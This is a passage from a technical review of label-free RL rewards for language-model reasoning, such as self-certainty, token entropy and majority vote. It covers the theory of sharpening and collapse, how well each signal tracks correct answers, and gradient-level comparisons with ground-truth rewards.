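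In one check, He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, fixed the rewards by the initial votes, and made 1,024 updates on those same rollouts. The vote reward reached 1.0, and accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. They take this as confirmation that training can reach the optimum in their formula. But the formula does not cover questions outside the training set, so it cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

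### One formula for both families

To extend the analysis, He and colleagues write most label-free rewards in terms of cross-entropy:

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)$$

Cross-entropy is the average surprisal under $p$ of outcomes drawn from $q$. In the framework, $p$ is one of the model's own distributions and $q$ is an anchor to compare it with. The reward is an increasing function of the average cross-entropy, taken with a plus or minus sign.

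| Reward | Distribution over | Anchor | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Next tokens | Uniform | + |
| Token entropy | Next tokens | The model's own distribution | − |
| Log-probability | Next tokens | All weight on the sampled token | − |
| Raw sequence probability | Next tokens | All weight on the sampled token | − |
| Cluster share | Answers | All weight on the response's answer | − |
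| Majority vote | Answers | All weight on the response's answer | − |

For cluster share, the cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Negating and exponentiating it gives that probability, which the share estimates. The majority vote has the same form, but it first sharpens the model's distribution over answers until only the top answer has any weight.

Rewards that share a formula do not necessarily lead to the same result. For the rewards with a minus sign, the proof sketch assumes that more probable responses get higher rewards. Among the token-level rewards, only raw sequence probability always has this property. Dividing the log-probability by length can rank a long response above a much more probable short one, and the token entropy reward does not use the sampled tokens' probabilities. Cluster share has the property for answers but not for whole responses.

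Self-certainty lacks the property, as He and colleagues acknowledge, though they still expect it to favour peaked distributions. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues argue that a self-certainty reward lowers entropy when every probability is a free parameter. In their proof, they infer lower entropy directly from a larger KL divergence, but that inference does not hold in general. In the earlier four-token example, moving from the 0.97 distribution to the 0.5 one raises both self-certainty and entropy.

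### Where each reward leads

Suppose a model can write four responses of equal length to a question. Three are different solutions that end in 12, each with probability 0.2, and one ends in 15, with probability 0.4. The most probable answer is 12, with a total probability of 0.6, but the most probable single response ends in 15.

Under a majority vote with $\beta=1$, ideal updates raise the share of 12 from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. All three solutions gain the same factor at each update, so in the limit each has a probability of one third. In general, the limit policy is the starting policy restricted to responses that reach the winning answer:

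$$\pi_\infty(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y'\text{ with the winning answer}}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}$$

Cluster share has the same limit here but approaches it more slowly. Its first ideal update multiplies the odds of 12 by $e^{0.6-0.4}=1.22$, compared with 2.72 for the vote.

The log-probability reward leads to 15. If the reward is the log-probability of the whole response under the current model, an ideal update raises every response's probability to the power $1+1/\beta$ and normalises. With $\beta=1$ it squares them, and three updates raise the probability of 15 from 0.40 to 0.57, 0.84 and then 0.99. Dividing the reward by the length would slow this down but still lead to 15, because the four responses are equally long. The reward also changes the odds between solutions with the same answer. If the three solutions for 12 had started with slightly different probabilities, each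 update would have increased the ratios between them.

This process need not run all the way to a single response. Chen and colleagues show that if a frozen base model supplies both the reward and the reference, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto p_{\mathrm{base}}(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 1+\frac{1}{\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, the share of 15 would stop at 0.57. Even this milder target favours short responses more strongly than the base model does. At an average surprisal of 0.3 per token, squaring the probabilities multiplies the odds of a given 400-token response over a given 500-token one by $e^{30}$, or about $10^{13}$. When Chen and colleagues trained models toward this target, the responses quickly became very short. Dividing the log-probability by length gave early gains, which faded as the models learned to write repetitive text.

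Self-certainty can even favour an answer that was very unlikely at the start. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a model that writes only two tokens. The first token is B, C or W, with starting probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and only C is correct. The distribution of the second token is fixed, with a self-certainty of 0 after B, 2 after C and 4 after W.

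The first token's self-certainty is the same for every rollout, so the differences in reward come from the second token alone. Averaged over the two tokens, they amount to 0 for B, 1 for C and 2 for W. Ideal updates with $\beta=1$ then give:

| Updates | B (wrong) | C (correct) | W (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
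| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Greedy decoding gives a wrong answer at first, a correct one after the second update, and a wrong one again from the third update onward. Lu and colleagues prove the same rise and fall for small GRPO steps without a KL penalty. The probability of C peaks at 0.515 and then falls to zero, while the expected self-certainty grows without limit.

The winner started at 1 percent, so this is not sharpening of the initial distribution. If each first token stood for a different answer, a majority vote would have chosen B and greedy decoding would have been wrong throughout. Lu and colleagues chose the numbers to produce this result and held the second token's distributions fixed, so the example shows only that such a reversal is possible. The sharpening theorem therefore does not extend to self-certainty without further assumptions.

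Results also depend on how training uses the reward. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* includes an ablation that compares GRPO, using self-certainty as the reward, with training that maximises self-certainty directly as a loss function. The direct method also sharpens the distributions within each response. Its accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, whereas GRPO remained stable for the length of that run.

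### Many questions that share parameters

In the most extreme collapses, a model gives the same answer to every question. Sharpening the model's answers to each question toward the one it already favours for that question cannot produce this. It also cannot explain why He and colleagues' runs were stable with small training sets but unstable with 512 or more questions. Ding offers an explanation for both.

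The model in the theory gives one of two answers, + or −, to each question. Let $p$ be the probability of + and $z$ its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With three rollouts and a majority vote, the average push on $z$ per update, before the learning rate, is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

A rollout that answers + wins the vote unless both of the others answer −, so its chance of a reward is $1-(1-p)^2$. For a rollout that answers −, the chance is $1-p^2$. The drift is proportional to the difference between these chances, $2p-1$, multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which comes from the gradient. It is zero at $p=0.5$, favours the more likely answer on either side, and shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The formula is for REINFORCE, an older method that uses the reward itself as the advantage. With three rollouts, GRPO's average drift is exactly $\sqrt2$ times as large, so GRPO changes only the speed.

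The theory then joins $N$ questions through one shared parameter $v$:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Each $u_i$ belongs to one question, and the coupling $\lambda$ sets how strongly the shared parameter moves every answer. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a formatting habit or a preference for a particular number. On average, with learning rate $\eta$, the log-odds change at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

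where $\langle F\rangle$ is the mean drift over all questions. Each question's own parameter gets only $1/N$ of the training signal, whereas the shared parameter gets signal from every question.

If half the questions lean toward + and half toward −, equally strongly, the mean drift is zero and each question sharpens separately. Suppose noise then moves all the log-odds by 0.1 toward +. If every question started with log-odds of 0.5 for the favoured answer (a probability of 0.62), the questions leaning toward + drift further toward + at 0.067, and those leaning toward − drift further toward − at 0.047. The mean drift is about 0.01 toward +, so the shared shift grows. If the log-odds had started at 2 (a probability of 0.88), the drifts would be 0.076 and 0.084, and the mean drift would be 0.004 toward −, so the shared shift would shrink.

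The drift reaches its maximum of $F^*=0.096$ at log-odds of $\ln(2+\sqrt3)\approx1.32$. A shared push therefore grows while $p$ is between 0.21 and 0.79 and shrinks outside that range.

Collapse depends on whether the shift grows large enough before the questions leave this range. A question's own sharpening slows in proportion to $N$, but the growth rate of the shared shift does not depend on $N$. More questions therefore give the shift more time. Starting from log-odds of $a$, it grows by a factor of $e^{\Lambda}$ before the questions leave the range, with

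$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N\,\ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)}$$

Setting $\Lambda$ to its critical value $\Lambda_c$ gives the critical number of questions:

$$N_c = \frac{\Lambda_c}{\lambda^2\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

The critical value depends logarithmically on the size of the initial noise, and in Ding's simulations it was about 2.6. For a coupling of 0.1 and an initial confidence of $a=0.5$, the logarithm is 0.514 and $N_c$ is about 500. In simulations with those settings, the threshold was 536. Accuracy stayed near 80 percent well below the threshold, which was the share of questions whose initially favoured answer was correct. It fell to 50 percent well above the threshold, because every question converged on the same answer.

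Other simulations varied one setting at a time. Raising the coupling from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the threshold from 5,750 questions to 60. Increasing the batch size sixteenfold only about doubled the threshold. Using GRPO with 16 rollouts instead of three raised it from 548 to 1,557. Adam raised it about ninefold at the same coupling, but the threshold still depended on $1/\lambda^2$. When all questions started outside the uncertain range, no answers changed, even with ten times as much training.

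The estimate of 500 questions is close to the size at which the language-model runs failed, but it assumes a coupling of 0.1, which was chosen for illustration. A coupling of 0.05 would give about 2,000 questions, and 0.2 would give about 130. Ding did not test any pretrained language models, and no one has measured the coupling in a large one.

### A test on small Transformers

Ding tested the theory on two-layer Transformers. Given six digits, the network had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained the networks briefly with labels, then on majority votes alone.

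One design is an ordinary Transformer. The other subtracts the network's output for the same digits with the two halves swapped, so any change that would push all answers the same way cancels out. With this second design, none of 168 runs collapsed. Ding then added an adjustable output bias to restore the coupling between questions. Once the added coupling was at least as strong as a question's effect on its own answer, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. These results are good evidence that a shared direction causes this kind of collapse. For one ordinary network, collapse also became more common with more questions, from none of six runs with 16 questions to all six with 512 or more.

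The theory was much less successful at predicting which settings would collapse. Ding measured the couplings in each network before vote training and used them in a simulation. The simulation correctly predicted the majority outcome for 71 percent of the 154 combinations of settings and training-set size. Always predicting collapse would have been correct for 73 percent. The average chance of collapse in the simulation was 46 percent, while the actual rate was 71 percent.

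The theory was better at ranking the runs. Given one run that collapsed and one that did not, it assigned the higher risk to the collapsing run about 87 percent of the time. Much of that success came from identifying the networks with no shared direction. In the most confident ordinary network, the theory predicted that a shared push would barely grow, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

Part of the error comes from changes in the couplings during training. Networks also have a protective coupling, through which sharpening the answer to one question makes the network more confident in other questions' own answers. In one network, this coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 within one pass through the data. The ordinary networks changed much less, so their errors need another explanation.

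Another experiment added a reward for keeping the two answers equally common across each batch. With enough weight on this reward, the networks no longer gave one answer to everything, but their accuracy still fell to about chance. They had learned an arbitrary rule that split the inputs evenly. A balanced mix of answers is therefore not a reliable sign that training is going well.

### Which steps carry over to certainty

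Ding's equations describe votes, but the point about shared parameters should also apply to self-certainty and the other token-level rewards, because it depends on gradients and not on the source of the reward. Any parameter that affects every response receives signal from every question, while parameters specific to one question receive less signal as the training set grows.

The cancellation between questions probably does not carry over to certainty rewards. Under a vote, questions with different most common answers push the shared parameter in opposite directions, so collapse has to start from an imbalance. Under a certainty reward, every question can push the parameter in the same direction from the first update. For example, if repetitive text has peaked next-token distributions for every question, a general tendency to repeat raises the reward on all of them. The shared parameter would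 then move even without noise to amplify, and the formula for $N_c$ would not apply.

The drift would also need a new formula. Under a vote, it depends only on the answers' probabilities and points toward the more likely answer. In the two-token example of Lu and colleagues, it depends on how certain the model is after each first token, and it ends up pointing toward an answer that started with a probability of 1 percent.

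It is also doubtful that certainty rewards protect confident models as a vote does. GRPO on votes stops learning from a question once all its rollouts agree, but certainty scores still produce updates. A model that has settled on its answers could therefore keep changing how it writes them, and if those changes affect a shared parameter, they could eventually change the answers too.

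## How well each signal tracks correct answers

Whether a label-free reward helps depends partly on how well it matches correctness before training starts. Researchers test this by scoring responses a model has already written and comparing the scores with an answer key. Because the model has not yet been trained to raise its score, these tests separate the quality of a signal from the effects of optimising it.

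### Choosing among finished responses

Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty as a way to pick one response out of many. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 64 responses to each question in four sets: LiveBench-Math (whose problems were released after the model), GSM8K, MATH (the larger set from which MATH-500 comes) and CRUXEval-O (which asks for the output of short Python programs). The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with 32 responses per question for LiveBench-Math and 64 for the rest.

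| Choice | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readable answer | 17.66 | 82.08 | 49.09 | 42.93 |
| Most self-certain response | 22.01 | 88.90 | 56.70 | 45.83 |
| Majority vote | 26.25 | 90.99 | 63.40 | 50.42 |
| Vote weighted by certainty rank | 26.69 | 90.95 | 64.10 | 50.85 |

The most certain response was correct more often than the first readable one on every set, so self-certainty carries information about correctness. Its gain over that baseline was 39 to 77 percent of the vote's gain, so it carries less information than the vote.

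The last row combines the two signals. Kang and colleagues rank the $N$ responses by self-certainty, and the response at rank $r$ adds $(N-r+1)^p$ votes to its answer. With $p=0$ this is an ordinary vote, and with a very large $p$ the most certain response determines the result. In the earlier invented group of eight, four responses gave 12 but the two most certain gave 15. Setting $p=0.3$ leaves 12 ahead by 6.2 votes to 4.9, while $p=1.2$ puts 15 ahead by 24.8 to 24.5. The table uses $p=1.2$, which improved on the ordinary vote by at most 0.7 points and lowered accuracy by 0.04 points on GSM8K. The best $p$ on MATH varied with the number of responses, and Kang and colleagues found it by trying values on the test questions, so even this small gain may be slightly overstated.

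Another rule they tried shows that certainty can mislead. It picks the answer whose responses have the highest average self-certainty, however few responses give that answer. On MATH it scored 46.92 percent with 8 responses but only 32.94 percent with 64, well below a single response. An answer that appears once can have an extreme score, while the average for an answer shared by 30 responses is near the middle of the range. A larger sample contains more answers that appear only once. A similar rule also did badly with PaLM in the original self-consistency experiments.

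### Easy questions and correct responses

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measure separately how well a model's certainty distinguishes easy questions from hard ones and how well it distinguishes correct from wrong responses to the same question. Only the second can help GRPO, because it compares responses within each question.

The main statistic is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, and gets nine responses right on the first and one right on the second. If all responses to the first question score 1 and all responses to the second score 0, the AUROC for the twenty responses together is 0.9. Within each question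 it is 0.5, because all the scores are equal.

The study tests five reasoning models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and two years of AIME problems. The second column below gives the AUROC within questions. The third gives the chance that, of two questions, the one the model answers correctly more often also has the higher average certainty.

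| Certainty measure | Within questions | Between questions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Gap between top and twentieth token | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Log-probability of the top token | 0.528 | 0.659 |

Self-certainty ranks a wrong response above a correct one to the same question about 38 percent of the time. Its score ranges from 0.67 on Qwen3-8B to 0.53 on GPT-OSS-20B. Negative entropy is barely better than chance on average, and it is at chance or slightly below for both Qwen models and the larger Gemma model. All these scores use only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so self-certainty here leaves out the long tail of unlikely tokens that dominates Intuitor's version.

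Questions that a model always or never answers correctly account for part of the between-question advantage. When Zhou and colleagues dropped those questions, the between-question figure for the gap measure fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its lead over the within-question figure was no longer statistically clear. The same was true of self-certainty.

The certainty of early tokens carries much information about how hard the question is but almost none about whether the particular response is correct. Information about correctness is concentrated near the end, and scoring only the final answer gives a within-question AUROC of 0.633. Digits, symbols and punctuation have higher average certainty than words, and the later pieces of a word have higher certainty than the first, so a response can score well because of its format. In a vote among 256 responses, weighting each by its certainty rank over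 the last 500 tokens raised accuracy from 78.71 to 79.71 percent, a gain as modest as Kang and colleagues'.

Two studies of Intuitor seem to disagree about whether self-certainty distinguishes correct responses from incorrect ones. Both compare the self-certainty of the two groups using the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group tends to score higher than another. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports a clearer separation on MATH-500 after training with Intuitor than after training with ground-truth rewards. Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, ran the test on Qwen2.5-3B and concluded that self-certainty cannot distinguish the two groups.

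The effect sizes that Ghimire and colleagues report in *PRISM* are AUROCs, since they match the test statistic divided by the number of correct–incorrect pairs. The value is 0.44 for the untrained model, so correct responses tended to have slightly lower self-certainty, and 0.59 after Intuitor training. A separate model trained to check reasoning step by step scored 0.89 on the untrained model's responses. Both studies found some separation between correct and incorrect responses after Intuitor training, but the Intuitor paper trained for about one pass through the data and *PRISM* for six. Accuracy on MATH-500 had dropped to 12.4 percent by the end of the *PRISM* run, and the 0.59 comes from a model whose performance had already deteriorated badly. Both papers also evaluate with greedy decoding, which gives one response per question, so their tests compare responses to different questions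 and don't measure how well self-certainty ranks responses to the same question, which is the ranking GRPO uses.

Ghimire and colleagues also found almost no correlation between average reward and average accuracy over 300 training steps for self-certainty, token entropy or log-probability. A developer without labels therefore cannot tell from a rising reward whether accuracy is rising. The result is weak evidence about how well the reward ranks responses before training, because it concerns batch averages from a model that is already optimising the reward.

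Response length complicates all of these measurements. For Qwen3-14B on 500 GSM8K questions, *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.706 for average token entropy and 0.849 for response length alone, and entropy added nothing once length was known. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, entropy was near chance at 0.520 because the model was often confidently wrong. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.699 for entropy on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, similar to the GSM8K result. Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty, unlike the other certainty measures they tried, was largely unrelated to length on LiveBench-Math, but this finding was for one Llama model.

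### How far to trust a majority

The comparable measurement for consensus is how often the most common answer is correct. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) used the *DAPO* team's question set and drew 64 responses per question from Qwen3-4B-Base and from OctoThinker-8B, a Llama-based model with extra training in mathematics. The most common answer was correct more often when more responses agreed on it, and its accuracy dropped sharply when few did. At least one of the 64 responses was correct much more often than the most common answer was, so in many groups the vote would have penalised a correct response.

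A majority vote can be far more accurate than the individual responses it counts. Yu and colleagues report that, before training, OctoThinker-8B had a pass@1 of 29.8 percent on MATH-500 and a majority-vote accuracy of 64.4 percent. On AIME 2024, the figures were 1.9 and 10.0 percent. The model could more than double its pass@1 on MATH-500 by learning to give its existing majority answers every time.

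Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the vote's errors into two kinds. In one, the answer that the model is most likely to give is wrong. In the other, the sampled majority differs from that most likely answer by chance. They work with questions that have two possible answers and an odd number $m$ of rollouts. If each rollout is correct with probability $\rho$, the chance of the second kind of error is at most

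$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

More rollouts therefore reduce only the second kind. With $\rho=0.6$, a majority vote is wrong about 21 percent of the time with 15 rollouts and about 5 percent with 65. With $\rho=0.4$, it is wrong about 79 percent of the time with 15 rollouts and about 95 percent with 65, so adding rollouts makes the vote wrong more often. The two cases can't be distinguished from the votes alone, because a strong wrong majority looks the same as a strong correct one.

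GRPO's normalisation adds to the problem when agreement is weak. If a share $f$ of the group matches the majority answer, each matching response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. This is +2.65 with two matches out of sixteen and +0.58 with twelve. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) argues that this amplifies label errors, because the least reliable votes give each matching response the largest advantage. The total positive weight in the group varies less. It is proportional to $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, which is 0.33 for two matches and 0.43 for twelve.

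### Comparing whole updates

He et al. define label accuracy as the share of questions whose majority answer is correct. It can be low even in runs that succeed. When Qwen3-4B-Base starts training on DeepScaleR, a set of competition-style problems, only 34 percent of its majority answers are correct. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that label accuracy is the wrong measure. Each training step adds up contributions from hundreds of questions, so they compare the whole update that majority votes would produce with the one from ground-truth rewards.

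Wilson and colleagues start with the gradient of each response's log-probability, which is the direction to change the model's weights to make that response more likely. The gradient has one number per weight, too many to store for thousands of responses. They compress it to 65,536 numbers with a count sketch, which assigns each weight at random to one of 65,536 slots, gives it a random sign, and adds up the values in each slot. Sketches roughly preserve the angle between gradients. The cosine of that angle, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, stays within 0.004 of its exact value.

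Before clipping has any effect, a GRPO update is the sum of these gradients, each multiplied by its response's advantage. Changing the reward changes only the multipliers, so the stored gradients give the update for any reward on the same responses. Wilson and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but do not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it changes their results for the vote by at most 0.01.

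A cosine of 1 would be too strict a standard on a limited set of questions. Most of each question's gradient is specific to that question, so even ground-truth updates from different questions point in somewhat different directions. To find a realistic ceiling, Wilson and colleagues split the questions into random halves and compare the ground-truth updates from the two halves. The cosine between these updates ranges from 0.37 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 0.84 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Wilson and colleagues then compare the majority-vote update on one half with the ground-truth update on the other.

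The final step corrects for the noise that comes from having a limited number of questions. Let $X$ be the cosine between vote and ground truth across the halves, $Y$ between ground truth and ground truth, and $Z$ between vote and vote. The corrected cosine is

$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

It estimates the cosine between the two average updates, which is the value that the cosine from a real batch approaches as the batch grows. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, $X$ is 0.834, $Y$ is 0.842 and $Z$ is 0.831, so the estimate is 0.997. Across five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the estimates for majority vote run from 1.00 to 1.01, and every 95 percent interval includes 1. Sampling error can push an estimate above 1. The intervals for the two Llama models are wide, with lower ends of 0.92 and 0.94, so they still allow an angle of about 20 degrees between the average updates.

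The certainty rewards were lower on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. For rewards that are either 1 or 0, the second column gives the share of responses whose reward differs from ground truth.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Intuitor, length-controlled | – | 0.969 |
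| Answer of a randomly chosen response | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Intuitor | – | 0.902 |
| Response length | – | −0.415 |

A cosine of 0.975 is an angle of 13 degrees, and 0.902 is 26 degrees. The random-response reward picks one response at random and rewards every response with the same answer, so an answer's chance of being rewarded equals its share of the group. On average, this reward therefore gives the same update as cluster share when advantages are only mean-centred. Cluster share should then have the same corrected cosine as the random-response reward, about 0.961, which is slightly worse than the majority vote's.

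Intuitor's result depends heavily on the model, and correcting for response length does not always help:

| Model | Intuitor | Intuitor, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.902 | 0.969 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.536 | 0.959 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.855 | 0.786 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.883 | 0.756 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the raw reward is 58 degrees away from ground truth, and nearly all of that difference is linked to length. The independence from length that Kang and colleagues reported therefore does not hold for every model. On the Llama models, controlling for length makes the reward match ground truth less closely. Both Llama models are instruction-tuned and all the Qwen models are base models, so the difference between the two groups could come from either the model family or the instruction tuning.

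### Shrinkage and misdirection

The corrected cosine describes an average over endless questions, whereas training uses finite batches. To describe a single batch, Wilson and colleagues split the vote's update into a part along the ground-truth update and a part perpendicular to it:

$$G_{\mathrm{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\mathrm{truth}} + E_\perp$$

They call $\beta$ shrinkage, and it acts like a smaller learning rate. The other part, $E_\perp$, is misdirection, and only misdirection turns the update. If $R$ is the length of $E_\perp$ relative to the ground-truth update, then

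$$\cos(G_{\mathrm{vote}}, G_{\mathrm{truth}}) = \frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+R^2}}$$

For the first batch of 256 questions on Qwen3-4B-Base, $\beta$ is −0.055 and $R$ is 0.43. The vote's update therefore goes slightly further in the ground-truth direction than the ground-truth update does, and it has a perpendicular component 43 percent as long as the ground-truth update. The cosine between the two updates is 0.93.

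These figures cover only 164 of the 256 questions. For each of the other 92, all sixteen responses got the same ground-truth reward, almost always 0, so there was no ground-truth gradient to compare with. In a real run, a vote still rewards shared wrong answers on those questions. Including them leaves the corrected cosine close to 1, at 0.985, but raises $R$ to 0.75, and the cosine for the batch comes to about 0.89.

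Some of the agreement may have little to do with mathematics. At the start of training, a third of this model's responses had no readable final answer. Both rewards give such responses zero, so both updates favour finishing with a readable answer. Repeating the comparison on only the responses with readable answers would show how much this contributes.

### Why some errors cancel

A wrong vote has little influence on its own question because every question updates the same weights. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along one question's gradient changed the model's output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 questions on the Qwen3 models, a question's own gradient accounted for 0.09 to 0.38 percent of the change in its output. This measure grows with the square of the step, so the contribution is more like 3 to 6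 percent of the step's size.

How training affects a mislabelled question therefore depends largely on the other questions. In the first batch on Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong for 76 of the 164 questions. Wilson and colleagues calculate that the update from majority voting would still raise the expected ground-truth reward on 82 percent of those 76.

For this to work, the errors must not all push the same way. Take $B$ vectors of length 1 with an average pairwise cosine of $\bar\rho$. The length of their sum is

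$$\sqrt{B\,(1+(B-1)\bar\rho)}$$

Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.022 between ground-truth gradients on questions where Qwen3-4B-Base had a correct majority, and 0.0066 where it had a wrong one. For the vote's errors, the averages were 0.0004 and 0.0002, no higher than a purely random reward gives. Even a small average cosine matters when many gradients are added together. The sum of 256 unrelated unit vectors has a length of about 16, but an average cosine of 0.022 raises it to about 41.

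If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions have wrong majorities, the relative misdirection follows from the same sum:

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical lengths of the error and the ground-truth gradient on one question, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ are their average cosines across questions. Suppose 40 percent of majorities are wrong, the two lengths are equal and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. The misdirection $R$ is then:

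| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e=0$) | Shared errors ($\rho_e=0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

With unrelated errors, a larger batch removes the misdirection however many labels are wrong. With shared errors, $R$ levels off at 0.40.

Wilson and colleagues corrupted ground-truth rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. The first flips each reward at random. If 20 percent are flipped, a correct response has an expected reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6 but still favours correct responses on every question, so the average update keeps its direction. The second flips about the same number of rewards using a rule that marks the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct, which favours short responses on every question.

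| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

At 30 percent, the rule turns the update slightly away from ground truth, while random flips leave the direction unchanged. The same contrast appears in the other four models.

Certainty rewards are more like the length rule. Intuitor favours confident writing on every question, including those where the model's majority is already right, so its errors add up across the batch. The average cosine between its errors on different questions is about 0.05, compared with 0.0003 for the majority vote. The outcome also depends on how large the errors are and how much of the ground-truth direction remains alongside them. Intuitor, the learned reward model and the length-based flips all have average cosines between 0.04 and 0.055, but their corrected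 cosines range from −0.13 to 0.98.

### Learning from other questions' votes

The sharpening theorem treats each question separately. Under that assumption, a vote can only make the model repeat its own majority answer. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a bound on the error after training. The bound includes the share of questions whose most likely answer is wrong, and using more rollouts in the vote does not reduce that term. Wilson and colleagues accept that a vote adds no information about the question it labels, but argue that a model can learn from votes on other questions. The two positions are compatible because the theorem leaves out weights shared across questions and the bound is only an upper limit on the error. He and colleagues tested the theorem with a single training question, so the model had no votes on other questions to learn from.

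To look for such learning, Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of questions, once with majority votes as rewards and once with ground-truth rewards. They tested the model on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. Before training, the majority answer among 64 samples was wrong on 66 of these problems and correct on 68. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, 13 of the 66 wrong majorities (20 percent) had become correct, and 3 of the 68 correct ones had become wrong. When two sets of samples from the same trained model are compared, only 7 percent of wrong majorities become correct by chance. Almost none of the test problems were in the training data, so the improvement must have come mostly from training on other questions.

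Most of the gain still came from sharpening. On all 500 problems, majority-vote rewards raised pass@1 by 23.7 percentage points, about 90 percent of the 26.2-point gain from ground-truth rewards. They raised maj@64, the accuracy of the majority answers, by only 2.6 points, from 74.7 to 77.2 percent. This was about a quarter of the gain from ground-truth training, which reached 84.5 percent. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly narrow the maj@64 gap after ten steps, so misdirection within single batches probably isn't the cause.

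The vote's errors may instead build up over time. From step 3 to step 11, errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.400 for ground-truth gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. The sum of the vote's errors grew slightly faster than it would have if they were unrelated. A small shared component has more time to accumulate in a longer run, or in one that returns to the same questions many times.

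Votes from the current model also worked much better than votes from the frozen starting model, which were nearly as accurate. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the current model's responses with the starting model's majority answers, which were right on 33 percent of questions, compared with 35 percent for the current model's own. The starting model's labels produced only 63 percent of the ground-truth component of the update, compared with 98 percent for the current model's labels.

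The training evidence is much narrower than the gradient evidence, since it comes from one model and runs of 26 steps. Qwen models can also improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness. At step 10, two ground-truth updates on different questions had an unusually low cosine similarity of about 0.27, and a second run with a different random seed showed the same unexplained dip. After step 15, the entropy of the vote-trained model rose sharply, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyse what followed. They also compared raw gradients, but the Adam optimiser rescales each weight's gradient, which can change the direction of the step.

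## Head-to-head results from short training runs

Three studies have trained the same model with majority-vote and self-certainty rewards and tested both versions on the same questions. At good checkpoints, the majority-vote version usually scores a few points higher on mathematics. The self-certainty version did better on code in the one study that tested coding. These differences are small compared with the gains over the untrained model, and in base models a large part of those gains seems to come from learning to finish a response with a readable answer.

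### The first results

Zuo and colleagues trained models on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, from 35.6 to 68.1 percent on AMC (an easier high-school competition) and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond it fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. At the start of the AIME run, the majority answer was correct on only 37 percent of the questions, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct because the model's wrong answers rarely agreed with one another.

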